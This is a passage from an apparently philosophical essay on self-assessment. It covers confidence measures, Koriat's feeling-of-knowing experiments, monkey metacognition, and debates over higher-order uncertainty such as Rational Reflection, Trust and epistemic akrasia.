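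This measure does not assume bell curves and works for questions of any kind. Someone who can tell her 80% answers from her 90% answers also scores higher on it than someone who lumps them together. However, it ignores what the confidence levels mean. If Varied attached 60% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones, its confidence would carry as much information as before, but its AUROC would drop from 1 to 0. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, counts it as an advantage that the measure assumes no order among the levels. That may be an advantage for a researcher with a full record of the answers, but a listener who takes "95%" to mean "probably right" would be worse off than if she had heard no confidence level at all.

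Each measure suits a different purpose. A listener who must take a speaker's stated confidence at face value needs it to have both good calibration and good resolution. A listener who can learn how often the speaker is right at each level of confidence needs only good resolution. A psychologist who wants to measure how well people judge their own performance, separately from how well they perform, needs a measure such as the M-ratio.

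### Reliability that one cannot recognise

All these measures score self-assessment by its results. Ada scores well because her cutoffs of 0.45 and 0.55 match the size of her errors, but she may know nothing about cutoffs or errors. Perhaps she just finds that she sometimes has an opinion about whether she feels cold and sometimes doesn't. Internalists can object that this is not competence, because Ada cannot find any reason, by reflection, to think her opinions are better than guesses.

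The philosopher Laurence BonJour raised a classic version of this objection in 1980. He imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks this belief is irrational because, from Norman's own point of view, it is true only by accident.

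Ada's case also shows why the objection matters in practice. Suppose she falls ill and her readings can now be off by up to 0.2. If she keeps the same cutoffs, one in sixteen of her reports will be false. She will keep quiet no more often than before, so she will have no hint that anything is wrong. Someone who understood why she kept quiet near the line, and who learnt that her readings had become worse, could keep quiet whenever they fell between 0.3 and 0.7. She would be silent 40% of the time but would make no false reports.

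Reliabilists can reply that such understanding depends on reliability too. If Ada believes that her readings are never off by more than 0.05, that belief is useful only if she has a reliable way of arriving at it. If she must also recognise that this way is reliable, she needs a further belief, and so on without end. If she may stop somewhere and rely on an ability she has not checked, the internalist must explain why she could not have done so at the start. Understanding her old errors also would not protect her when she fell ill. It might even make her more confident in her false reports, unless she could also detect that her errors had grown.

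People also have many abilities whose reliability they have never examined. Someone can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without knowing how she does it or how often she gets it wrong, and it would be strange to deny that she is good at it. Servajean and Servajean argue similarly, on practical grounds, that what matters to users of an AI system is whether its confidence predicts its accuracy, not whether the process behind that confidence is genuine self-monitoring.

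The internalist is right that Ada and her listeners are in different positions. A friend who has compared her past reports with the facts has a good reason to trust the next one, whereas Ada may have none. This is a reason to want more than reliability, but it doesn't show that she judges her feelings badly. She can give reports that are almost always true as long as her readings stay accurate, though she has no way to tell when they stop being accurate.

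## How people and animals judge what they know

Someone who cannot recall a name may still feel sure she knows it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, and it is puzzling because she seems to be judging a memory she can't reach. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested the feeling in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. He asked factual questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. People who could not answer said whether they felt they knew, then tried to pick the answer from a list, such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. The feeling predicted fairly well which answers they would recognise.

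The feeling of knowing an answer also affects what people do next. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that when people had no answer to offer, they searched their memories for longer if they felt they knew it.

Hart suggested that memory includes a monitor, which detects whether an item is stored even when the person can't retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares the monitor to a computer's directory, which lets one check whether a file is on the disk without opening it. A monitor would save people from searching for things they never learnt. It would also give them direct access to one fact about their own minds, whether a memory is there.

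On the rival account, people have no such directory and use cues to infer whether they know an answer. For example, the question may contain familiar words, or part of the answer may come to mind. Another cue is fluency, meaning how easily someone reads a question or thinks of an answer. People can make this inference unconsciously and notice only the resulting feeling.

### Judging by how much comes to mind

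Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, developed the cue-based account in most detail. His accessibility model has four steps:

1. A person asked a question starts searching her memory for the answer.
2. The search brings up fragments, such as a first letter, a related fact or a similar name. Some are right and some are wrong, and she cannot check them against the stored answer.
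3. The more fragments come up, and the more easily, the more strongly she feels that she knows.
4. Most of what people retrieve is right, so the feeling usually predicts whether they will recognise the answer.

Earlier experiments could not test step 3 properly. In one, people had to report three letters of a string they had memorised, guessing if necessary, and their feeling of knowing rose with the number of correct letters. Koriat objects that this explains little, because it does not show how people could tell which of their letters were correct.

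He therefore let people report as few letters as they liked. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, they spent 18 seconds naming the colours of words on a screen, a task meant to stop them rehearsing the letters. Then they reported the letters they remembered, rated their chances of recognising the string on a scale from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out of eight strings.

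| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

Students who reported no letters did no better at recognition than guessing, which would give 12.5%. Those who reported one letter did much better than they expected. Overall, though, the number of letters students reported was a good guide to both how well they expected to do and how well they did.

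Wrong letters distinguished the two accounts. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had a higher average feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, but usually a lower recognition rate. Twice, a student reported the entire string from the previous trial, so all four letters were wrong. The average feeling of knowing on those two trials was 90.

Such mistakes did little harm because they were rare. Of the letters students reported, 89% were correct. The total number of letters reported correlated 0.83 with the number of correct letters and zero with the number of wrong ones. A student who relied on the total was therefore unknowingly relying on the number of correct letters.

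The 89% may partly reflect the students' skill at telling which letters to trust, because the scoring rule gave them a reason to hold back doubtful ones. They earned a point for each correct letter, but nothing at all if any reported letter was wrong. Koriat can explain this skill without direct access, since he holds that correct fragments come to mind more easily than wrong ones. But this explanation depends on ease as well as quantity, and the table measures only quantity.

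The experiment is also consistent with a mixed view, on which people both consult a monitor and are swayed by stray letters. Testing that view requires questions whose cues are misleading.

### Questions that most people get wrong

Koriat came across such questions by accident. In 1975 he gave people pairs of opposites from languages they did not know, such as *chou* and *mei*, and asked which word meant "beautiful" and which "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, slightly better than chance, perhaps because certain sounds suggest certain meanings in every language. More surprisingly, they had some idea of when they were right. Their accuracy rose from 54% for answers they called wild guesses to 66% for those they felt most sure of.

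People cannot have direct access to a memory of a word they have never heard. In a second study, Koriat added many word pairs for which most people choose the wrong translation. On those pairs, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. They had been sensing which translation most people would find natural, which in the original list was usually the correct one.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, repeated the test with general knowledge. Forty-one students answered 105 two-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. He sorted the questions by whether at least 28 students had chosen the same answer, a level of agreement that is unlikely by chance. The last column of the table gives the gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy. This measure of resolution runs from −1, when every wrong answer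 has higher confidence than every right one, to 1, when the reverse is true.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Link between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most students chose the right answer | 35 | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 |
| Most students chose the wrong answer | 13 | −0.24 |

On the 13 deceptive questions, students were right 23% of the time, but their confidence averaged 69%. Better-informed students showed the same reversal as the rest. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports this reversal across 16 experiments in several domains.

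It also appears when people have no answer to give, the situation Hart's monitor was meant to explain. In a 1995 study by Koriat, people's feeling of knowing an answer they could not recall correlated with later recognition at 0.31 on ordinary questions and −0.18 on deceptive ones. If a monitor were detecting the right answer in memory, the correlation on deceptive questions should still have been positive.

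But popularity may not fully explain confidence. When Koriat compared 13 ordinary questions with the 13 deceptive ones, matched for how many students had agreed, confidence in the popular answer exceeded confidence in the unpopular one by 16 percentage points on the ordinary questions but by only 5 on the deceptive ones. If confidence depended only on popularity, the two gaps should have been about equal. Some of the students who chose the unpopular answer to a deceptive question may have been confident because they knew it was right.

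Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that a person answers a question by drawing a small sample of considerations from a pool that most people share, and that her confidence depends on how far they agree. This would explain why the students' confidence followed popularity even though they couldn't see one another's answers. Suppose the question is whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 70% of the considerations in the pool favour Sydney. If each person samples three and goes with the majority, 78% of people will choose Sydney, and on average 81% of their considerations will support that choice. The 22% who correctly choose Canberra will have an average of only 71% of theirs supporting it, so they will be less confident even though they are right.

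Speed is related to confidence in the same way. In the 2008 study, students reached popular answers faster than unpopular ones, and they were more confident in quick answers whatever the type of question. Quick answers were more often right on ordinary questions but more often *wrong* on deceptive ones. The students followed the rule that a quick answer is probably true, even on questions where it didn't hold.

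Self-assessment succeeds only when the cues people use stay correlated with the truth. In everyday life they usually do, because people pick up most of their information from the world they are asked about. For example, someone who guesses that the larger of two cities is the one with the more famous football team will do well with most pairs of cities. But an examiner can make the same person look self-aware or deluded by changing the share of trick questions. The correlation over all 105 of Koriat's questions was 0.24, and it would have been higher if he had not sought out deceptive ones.

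### Monkeys that decline a test

Animals cannot report a feeling of knowing, but they can act on one. In an experiment the psychologist Robert Hampton described in 2001, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others to earn a peanut. On most trials, a monkey could decline the test before the choices appeared and receive a guaranteed but less attractive food pellet. On the remaining trials, it had to take the test.

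The monkeys did better on tests they chose than on tests they were forced to take, so they were declining when they were more likely to fail. They also declined more often when Hampton had left out the first picture, leaving nothing to remember. Because they decided before the test appeared, they could not have been reacting to how hard it looked. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, says monkeys sometimes rely on "private" signals, which only the animal can detect.

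The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that the monkeys make flexible decisions but denies that they think about their own minds. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he suggests that a monkey could follow the rule "Take the test only if X was on the screen", where a memory image supplies X. If no image comes to mind, the monkey declines the test. A person using the same rule might explain, "I took the test if I could recall the picture", which describes her memory, but the rule itself concerns only the screen. Hampton's private signals don't show that monkeys think about their own minds, because an animal can use a memory that only it has without representing it *as* a memory.

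Monkeys also opt out of tests of perception, such as judging which of two lines is longer. A wrong answer leads to a boring wait, and the monkeys opt out more often as the lines become more alike. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, explain this as an appraisal of risk. On their account, the monkey imagines pressing each key, expects neither to bring a reward, and finds opting out more appealing.

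Carruthers and Williams cite two findings in support. First, capuchin monkeys, which had seemed unable to opt out sensibly, began to do so when they had to choose among six items instead of two, which made guessing much riskier. Second, Nicholson and colleagues (2019) gave autistic and non-autistic adults a version of the monkeys' task and also asked them to state their confidence in answers to similar problems. If opting out relies on awareness of one's own uncertainty, people who are good at one task should tend to be good at the other, but the correlation was close to zero. The autistic adults opted out as well as the others but were worse at stating their confidence, as Carruthers had predicted years earlier from evidence that autistic people often find it harder to attribute mental states. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that people might instead have two separate metacognitive abilities,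 only one of which uses concepts of mental states.

Other evidence suggests that judging a memory is a separate process from having it. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes studies in which monkeys with impaired function in part of the prefrontal cortex behaved as if they did not know things they knew. It also reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes. Carruthers could agree with that too, if "monitor" means only that one process regulates another.

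Monkeys also make some of the errors that Koriat found in people. In an experiment at the University of Rochester, monkeys bet tokens on their answers in a memory test. A low bet always earned one token, while the outcome of a high bet depended on whether the answer was right. Increasing the contrast of the pictures made them easier to see and made the monkeys more confident, so they bet high more often, but their answers were no more accurate.

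### Evaluation without self-description

The French philosopher Joëlle Proust holds that the monkeys' behaviour is metacognition in its own right, and that people share it. In *How does metacognition work?*, she argues that a thinker can evaluate her thinking without inspecting what she thinks or describing it to herself. The search for a name, for instance, may start slowly, take effort or keep changing direction, and the brain learns from experience which of these features of the activity tend to precede failure. The result is a feeling of confidence or doubt, which can guide action without being put into words. Recordings from rats' neurons suggest that the animals' uncertainty depends on features of this sort, such as how soon a neural response begins and how coherent it is.

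Proust and Carruthers agree that the monkey need not think "I don't remember", but they disagree about what it is evaluating. Carruthers thinks it weighs up an action and its likely reward, whereas Proust thinks it predicts whether an attempt to remember or perceive will succeed, and that this is a different task even if the prediction then affects what the animal does.

A novelist commenting on Proust's essay asked whether seeing that a room is dark should count as metacognition, since it also gives people a reason not to trust their eyes. Proust answered that darkness can work as a simple cue to press the light switch, without any assessment of one's own sight, and that metacognition begins when someone tries to make out an object in the dark and senses how the attempt is going. The distinction is clear enough in principle, but the two may lead to exactly the same behaviour, so Proust looks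 to neuroscience to tell them apart.

On either view, an animal can sort its likely successes from its likely failures without any concept of knowledge or memory. Proust (2019) thinks the word "metacognition" has misled people here, because the prefix "meta-" suggests a thought about another thought.

### Answering by looking outward

People have the concepts of knowing and believing, so they can also ask themselves directly whether they believe something. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that they usually answer by thinking about the world. A woman asked whether she believes there will be a third world war considers armies, alliances and governments, just as she would if asked whether there will be one. Alex Byrne, a philosopher at MIT, turned this observation into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

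The rule hardly ever gives a wrong answer, even though it looks unsound because any given person has no beliefs about most facts. To apply it, a person must first conclude that *p*, and anyone who concludes that *p* believes it. For example, N.N. has not heard of Lincoln's assassination. If he asks himself whether he believes that Lincoln is President, he can consider who is President and correctly answer that he does, even though the belief is false.

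Das and Salow's rule for knowledge has the same form but lacks this protection, since N.N. would wrongly conclude that he knows if he followed it. Looking outward is therefore a much better guide to what one believes than to whether one knows it.

The method also has trouble with beliefs that a person cannot readily access. If Jean, the unconfident examinee, does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, he would not discover this by looking outward, because he would find nothing in favour of that date except that it came to mind.

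Someone who wants to know how confident she is that something is true can ask how likely it is, but the answer may not match the confidence she already has. For example, a gambler who feels lucky may have a credence of one half that a die will land on six. If he thinks about the die, he will realise that the chance is one in six, and he may report that as his confidence but go on betting as though the chance were one half. His report is false as a description of his state of mind, but it is more useful than the truth about his credence to anyone who wants to know how the die will land.

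People still rely on the cues that Koriat studied when they look outward. To judge whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, a person has to draw on what comes to mind, and if that misleads her about the capital, she will also misjudge whether she knows it.

People are worse still at saying why they believe what they do. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, and chose the best. Yet 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have affected them.

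Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments largely by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would. Evans's method helps show how this could happen. A shopper who is asked why she prefers a pair of stockings looks at the stockings and notices a fine knit or a pleasant sheen. These may be good reasons for liking them, but the other three pairs had the same qualities. Carruthers and Williams draw on the same research when they discount what people say after taking the monkeys' tests. A person may sincerely report that she opted out because she noticed her own uncertainty, when the uncertainty would have been enough to make her opt out even if she hadn't noticed it.

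People can judge what they know well without knowing what makes them confident, as long as the cues they use are reliable. The students who went by the number of letters they could recall did well without knowing that they were using this cue. Errors arise when a cue stops being reliable. Kelley and Lindsay found in 1993 that people who had recently seen an answer to a general-knowledge question recalled it faster and were more confident that it was correct. If the answer they had seen was wrong, it would still come to mind quickly, as true answers usually do. Someone asked why she was so sure of it would probably talk about the subject of the question without mentioning that she had just read the answer.

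## Being unsure how confident one should be

Anyone who knows that quick answers can be wrong has a reason to doubt her own confidence, even if nothing has gone wrong. *Rational Reflection* (Christensen, 2010) describes Ava, who is forecasting whether the next US President will be a Democrat. She considers the likely candidates, public opinion and much else, and arrives at a credence of 0.7. But she doubts that 0.7 is exactly the credence her evidence supports, because wishful thinking may have swayed her or she may have failed to fit so much evidence together.

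Ava has higher-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what credence one's evidence supports. She may know exactly how confident she is without knowing how confident she ought to be, whereas the juror whose confidence slowly faded was unsure how confident she was.

Her doubt gives her no reason to change her forecast, because it gives her no more reason to think the forecast is too high than too low. Brayden, a staunch Republican, also has a credence of 0.7 that a Democrat will win. He then learns, from good psychological evidence, that he often overestimates the chance of outcomes he dreads and never underestimates it, so he ought to become less confident. What people think about the right credence can therefore affect which credence they should have.

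Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, argues from disagreement that a fully rational person can be unsure how confident to be. Suppose two equally able judges have heard the same case and share the same standards of reasoning, and one learns that the other, Judy, is less confident that the defendant is liable. If the first judge were certain what credence the evidence supports, she would learn from Judy's opinion only that Judy had misjudged the evidence, and she could ignore it. Most people think she should not ignore it, and if they are right, she should not have been certain. Michael Titelbaum and a few other philosophers accept that a judge who has weighed the evidence correctly may disregard Judy.

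### Rational Reflection

An obvious way to connect the two levels of opinion is to treat one's evidence as an expert. Let *Cr* be a person's credences and *Pr* the credences that would be rational in her situation, whatever they are. Rational Reflection is the principle that

*Cr*(*p* | *Pr*(*p*) = *c*) = *c*

A person's credence in *p*, given that the rational credence in *p* is *c*, should be *c*. It follows that her credence should equal the average of the credences she thinks might be rational, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be rational. If Ava thinks that 0.6 and 0.8 are equally likely to be right, the average is 0.7 and she can keep her forecast. If Brayden thinks that 0.5 and 0.7 are equally likely to be right, he should move to 0.6.

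The principle also yields a sensible result for a pilot in another of Christensen's examples. Flying alone in a small plane, she works out that she almost certainly has enough fuel to reach a more distant airstrip. Then she notices that her altimeter reads 10,825 feet, high enough for hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, to impair her reasoning while she still feels perfectly clear-headed. Hypoxia could make her too cautious as easily as too confident. But she is already nearly certain, so the rational credence can't be much higher than hers and could be far lower. The average therefore falls, and she should not rely on her calculation.

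Rational Reflection nevertheless fails in Williamson's row of three worlds, *x*, *y* and *z*, where one cannot tell neighbours apart. If all three are equally likely before any evidence, the rational credence in "I am at *y*" is 1/2 at *x* and at *z*, where the evidence leaves open two worlds including *y*, and 1/3 at *y*, where it leaves open all three. Given that the rational credence is 1/2, one must be at *x* or *z*, so the proposition is false. Given that it is 1/3, one must be at *y*, so the proposition is true. Rational Reflection requires these conditional credences to be 1/2 and 1/3, but the correct ones are 0 and 1.

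Williamson proves that this failure is typical. His theorem covers models with finitely many worlds, in which nobody knows anything false and the prior is *regular*, meaning it gives every world a positive probability. In such a model, Rational Reflection holds if and only if the evidence partitions the possibilities. That is, the worlds fall into separate groups, and in each world the evidence rules out everything outside that world's group and nothing inside it. A digital thermometer that always rounds correctly to the nearest degree gives this kind of evidence to anyone who can read it without error. Someone who sees "15" can rule out every temperature that doesn't round to 15, and would have had the same evidence at any temperature that does.

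One half of the proof is easy. Worlds in the same group share the same evidence, so they share the same rational credences. If the rational credence in *p* is *c* in each of several groups, then *p* also has a probability of *c* across all of them together. The other half shows that Rational Reflection forces the relation "possible for all one knows" to be transitive and symmetric:

- **Transitive.** Suppose *v* is possible from *w*, and *u* from *v*. At *v*, "I am at *u*" has some probability *b* above 0. By Rational Reflection, someone at *w* must have credence *b* in "I am at *u*", given that the rational credence in it is *b*. Since *b* is above 0, *u* must be possible from *w*.
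- **Symmetric.** Suppose *v* is possible from *w*. Let *q* be the proposition that one is in a world possible from *v*, and let *a* be its probability at *w*, which is above 0 because *v* is such a world. By transitivity, *q* has probability 1 in every world where it is true. If *a* were less than 1, then given that the rational credence in *q* is *a*, *q* would be certainly false, and Rational Reflection would fail. So *a* is 1. Every world possible from *w*, including *w* itself, is then possible from *v*.

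Rational Reflection thus requires more than the KK principle, which requires only that epistemic accessibility be transitive. While Lincoln was alive, N.N. could rule out that he was dead, but once Lincoln was dead, N.N. could not rule out that he was alive. Accessibility is therefore not symmetric for N.N., so Rational Reflection fails for N.N. even if the KK principle is true.

When evidence partitions the possibilities, people can always tell exactly what their evidence is and what credence it supports. The principle was meant to tell Ava how to handle her doubts, but it can hold throughout a model of this kind only if nobody in the model should have such doubts.

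### Chloe's clock

Christensen turns the conflict into a puzzle about an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 21, and Chloe looks at it from a few feet away. Given her eyesight, she should have a credence of 0.3 that it is at 21, 0.2 each for 20 and 22, 0.1 each for 19 and 23, and a little for positions further off. If the hand were elsewhere, the same pattern would be rational, centered on that position. Chloe is then given a chart that she has every reason to trust, showing which credences are rational for each of the hand's 60 possible positions.

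She is 70% confident that the hand is not at 21. According to the chart, her credence in 21 should be lower than 0.3 if the hand is not there. So she should think that 0.3 is probably too high and certainly not too low. If she divides her remaining 0.1 equally between 18 and 24, the average of the credences she thinks might be rational is only 0.195. She seems to be in Brayden's position, yet according to the chart her credence is already right.

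Christensen considers several ways out. Chloe could keep her credence of 0.3 and ignore what she thinks about its rationality, but that would be like the pilot ignoring the altimeter. Alternatively, seeing the chart might change which credences are rational for her. True information about rationality can have this effect. For example, a gambler rightly gives a horse a 40% chance of winning, and a perfectly reliable oracle then tells him that his evidence supports *at least* 40%. He should become more confident, because the oracle has ruled out only the possibility that he was too optimistic.

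The chart might also have been wrong from the start. Chloe has this exact visual experience only when the hand is at 21, so perhaps an ideal reasoner in her place would be certain of that position. Christensen replies that she has no grounds for such certainty. Even if she never confuses this experience with the very similar one she would have at 20, she has no reason to be sure that she doesn't.

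*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* rejects that reply. An estimate has random error if the same evidence sometimes goes with one outcome and sometimes with another. A doctor who is 80% confident that a patient has hepatitis, because 80% of patients with these symptoms have it, risks random error, but her credence is still right. An estimate has systematic error if it is wrong on average among cases with the same evidence. The paper holds that ideally rational people can suffer only from random error. Chloe thinks there is a 70% chance that the hand isn't at 21, but in situations exactly like hers the hand is always at 21. Because her error is systematic, her credences are not ideal and cannot refute a principle about ideal credences.

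On a more ordinary account of eyesight, a hand at 20 or 22 would sometimes look to be at 21. Chloe's credences would then depend on where the hand looked to be. They could be right whenever it looked to be at 21, wherever it really was, and she could be certain of that. The paper treats the pilot similarly. If hypoxia made her instruments harder to read without affecting her reasoning, she could be unsure whether she was hypoxic but certain that her credences were rational.

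The objection shows that ordinary measurement errors are not enough to produce the puzzle. But it assumes that an ideal credence matches how often a proposition is true in situations with exactly the same evidence, whether or not the person can tell which situation she is in. Christensen's reply to the demand for certainty relies on the fact that she may not be able to. Basing her credences on where the hand appears to be helps only if she can always tell where it appears to be. If appearances are not luminous, she might confuse two very similar ones, and the puzzle would return.

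### New Rational Reflection

The philosopher Adam Elga accepts the puzzle and changes the principle. The trouble with Rational Reflection, he argues, is that learning which credences are rational can be news even to someone who already has them. At *x*, the rational credence in "I am at *y*" is 1/2, but a person there who learned this would discover that she was not at *y*. She should then have the credence that her evidence would support together with this discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives Elga's principle, New Rational Reflection, as

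*Cr*(*p* | *Pr* is ideal) = *Pr*(*p* | *Pr* is ideal)

Here *Pr* is a particular assignment of credences to every proposition, which might be the ideally rational one. Rational Reflection treats rationality as an expert who shares one's evidence, and Elga's principle adds that the expert knows they are the expert.

This removes the pressure on Chloe to lower her credence. Her credence that the hand is at 21 should be 1 given that the credences on the chart for 21 are ideal, because the hand is then at 21. It should be 0 given that those for any other position are ideal. The weighted average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The principle also holds in the three-world model, because learning which credences are ideal there reveals which world one is in.

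But New Rational Reflection may permit too much. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, describe an expert who is known to be wrong. Either *a* or *b* is true, and the expert gives the true one a credence of only 0.2. Someone who is undecided between *a* and *b* can still satisfy New Rational Reflection towards this expert. If she learns that the expert's credence in *a* is 0.2, she becomes certain of *a*, and so would the expert after learning the same thing. Yet she knows from the start that the expert favours the false possibility. The principle restricts what she thinks once she knows exactly which credences are ideal, but it does not require her to think beforehand that those credences are any guide to the truth.

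### Trust and the value of free evidence

Dorst, in *Evidence*, proposes a principle between these two. In its simplest form, Trust says that

*Pr*(*p* | *Pr*(*p*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

Given that the rational credence in *p* is at least *t*, it is rational to have a credence of at least *t*. The full principle requires this to remain true when one takes any further information *q* into account:

*Pr*(*p* | *q* and *Pr*(*p* | *q*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

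To see why "at least" matters, suppose a painting is equally likely to be genuine or fake. If it is genuine, a visitor can tell that it is, but if it is fake, she can't tell either way. The rational credence that it is genuine is therefore 1 if it is genuine and 1/2 if it is fake. Given that the rational credence is *exactly* 1/2, the painting must be fake, so Rational Reflection fails. Given only that it is *at least* 1/2, a visitor looking at a fake learns nothing new, and 1/2 is still the right credence. More generally, Dorst argues that when rational credence in *p* tends to be higher if *p* is true, learning that it is at least *t* is never evidence against *p*, but learning that it is exactly *t* can be, because this also rules out higher values.

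Trust allows people to be very unsure how confident they should be, but it limits how far their confidence in a claim can rationally differ from their opinions about how confident they should be in it. If people should be at least 90% confident that they should be at least 90% confident in a claim, they should be at least 81% confident in it. Someone who should be 10% confident in a claim can rationally give at most a 1/9 chance to the possibility that they should be at least 90% confident in it.

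Dorst's main argument for Trust concerns the value of evidence. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that people facing a decision should never prefer to ignore evidence they can get without giving anything up. They should expect the option that looks best given the evidence to be at least as good as any option they could commit to without it. In his proof, Good assumed that people are always sure what their evidence supports. Dorst drops this assumption and considers models in which everyone starts from the same prior and updates it on the evidence. In those models, such evidence is always worth using exactly when Trust holds, for a person's present evidence and for any better-informed evidence.

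He conjectured that the same was true in general. Dorst and colleagues later found that it wasn't, and replaced Trust with a stronger principle, Total Trust, which covers estimates of quantities as well as credences in propositions. Total Trust is equivalent both to the claim that free evidence is valuable and to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

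Trust fails in the three-world model. The rational credence in "I am at *y*" is at least 1/2 only at *x* and *z*, so given that it is at least 1/2, one's credence in being at *y* should be 0. Suppose someone can buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if she is at *y*. Following her evidence, she buys at *x* or *z*, where her credence is 1/2, and loses 40 cents. At *y*, her credence is 1/3, so she sells and loses 60 cents. Her average loss over the three worlds is 46.7 cents. If she committed in advance to selling, she would gain 6.7 cents on average. A fixed credence of 0.4 would also be closer to the truth in every world.

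Dorst uses the term "effacing evidence" for cases like this, in which people should be sure that the rational credence in something is low if it is true and high if it is false. He notes that natural versions of Williamson's clock model also produce such cases, and concludes that no theory that allows them can be correct. He accepts that being rational can leave people worse off, as it would if someone threatened to empty the bank account of anyone with rational credences. In the ticket case, however, the person's options are worth the same whether or not she is rational, and she loses only because being rational leads her to choose the wrong one.

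If Dorst is right, the three-world model does not describe a possible state of rational evidence. Trust implies that if people should be sure of something, they should also be sure that they should be sure of it. If people should be sure of exactly what they are in a position to know, as seems natural on Williamson's approach, this is the KK principle. Dorst thinks accepting KK is better than giving up Trust. A defender of Williamson can reply that the losses are no stranger than the ignorance that produces them. If the person at *x* could tell that 1/2 was the rational credence, she would know that she was not at *y* and would not buy the ticket.

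Trust also has problems that do not depend on rejecting KK. Suppose the visitor looks at two paintings, each independently as likely to be genuine as fake. The rational credence that *both* are genuine is 1 if both are, 1/2 if only one is, and 1/4 if neither is. Suppose both are fakes. If the visitor conditions on the rational credence being at least 1/2, she rules out only the possibility that neither painting is genuine, which leaves three equally likely possibilities. Both paintings are genuine in one of the three, so her conditional credence should be 1/3, and Trust fails because it requires at least 1/2.

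Dorst answers that the model has to split the possibility that both paintings are genuine into cases, according to which painting the visitor is more securely certain about. If only the first is genuine, she leaves open only the cases where she is more secure about the first. This restores Trust, but it is hard to see how she could rule out the others.

### Holding a credence one thinks is probably irrational

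Akrasia traditionally means acting against one's own judgment about what is best to do. Epistemic akrasia means having a belief or credence that one judges irrational. Ava thinks her credence of 0.7 is probably not exactly the rational one, but few would object to her keeping it, because she thinks it is as likely to be too high as too low. The dispute is about people who think the rational credence is probably higher than theirs, or probably lower, and still don't change their own.

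Dorst argues that if higher-order uncertainty is ever rational, so is some epistemic akrasia. Suppose Selena and a colleague share evidence, and exactly one of them has the credences it supports. Selena is 90% confident that she does, while her colleague is 50% confident that Selena does. The rational credence that Selena does is therefore 0.9 if she does and 0.5 if her colleague does. The colleague considers these two possibilities equally likely, and so estimates the rational credence at 0.7 while having a credence of 0.5.

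Moving to 0.7 would not help him, because his own credence is one of the candidates, so the average would rise to 0.84. His credence matches the average only at 0, where he is certain he is the rational one, and at 0.9, where he and Selena agree, so no uncertainty remains. Dorst cites a general result of this kind, which Dov Samet proved in 1997. Anyone who knows that rational credences must always match this average has to be certain that rationality leaves no room for higher-order uncertainty.

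More extreme akrasia is harder to accept. Suppose a clock's hand is at 20, and a viewer should regard 19, 20 and 21 as equally likely. She knows that wherever the hand is, she should divide her confidence equally between its actual position and the two next to it. She should then be 2/3 confident that the hand is at 19 or 21. But if it is at either, she should be only 1/3 confident that it is at 19 or 21. So she could say, "The hand is probably at 19 or 21, and if it is, I should think that it probably isn't." Trust rules out this state of mind, but New Rational Reflection allows it.

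Philosophers disagree about whether such states can be rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others think a person's confidence in a conclusion can rationally differ from her view of how well the evidence supports it. On their view, if the pilot's fuel gauge and maps strongly support the conclusion that she has enough fuel, she should remain confident that she does, even while doubting that the evidence supports this. Sophie Horowitz objects that a pilot who reasoned this way on many flights could count all her conclusions as correct and infer from that record that altitude had never affected her reasoning.

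Titelbaum and Declan Smithies instead rule out akrasia by denying that rational people can be mistaken about what rationality requires. For Smithies, an ideally rational pilot would therefore stay confident that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this. This avoids the conflict, but it seems reckless to keep flying over the ocean after such a warning.

Horowitz takes the middle position that akrasia is rational only when people can expect their evidence to point away from the truth, as it does for certain propositions about a clock. Weatherson and other philosophers think this condition is too narrow.

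We can treat the pilot and Chloe differently without deciding exactly how much akrasia is rational. In the encyclopedia's version of the pilot's case, she knows that pilots at her altitude reach the correct conclusion from such calculations only half the time. Her doubt about her reasoning is therefore also a reason to doubt that she has enough fuel. Chloe, however, learns nothing new about the hand from her doubt. She thinks 0.3 is probably too high only because the hand may not be at 21, and she took that possibility into account when she settled on 0.3.

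## Whether an agent can check its own reliability

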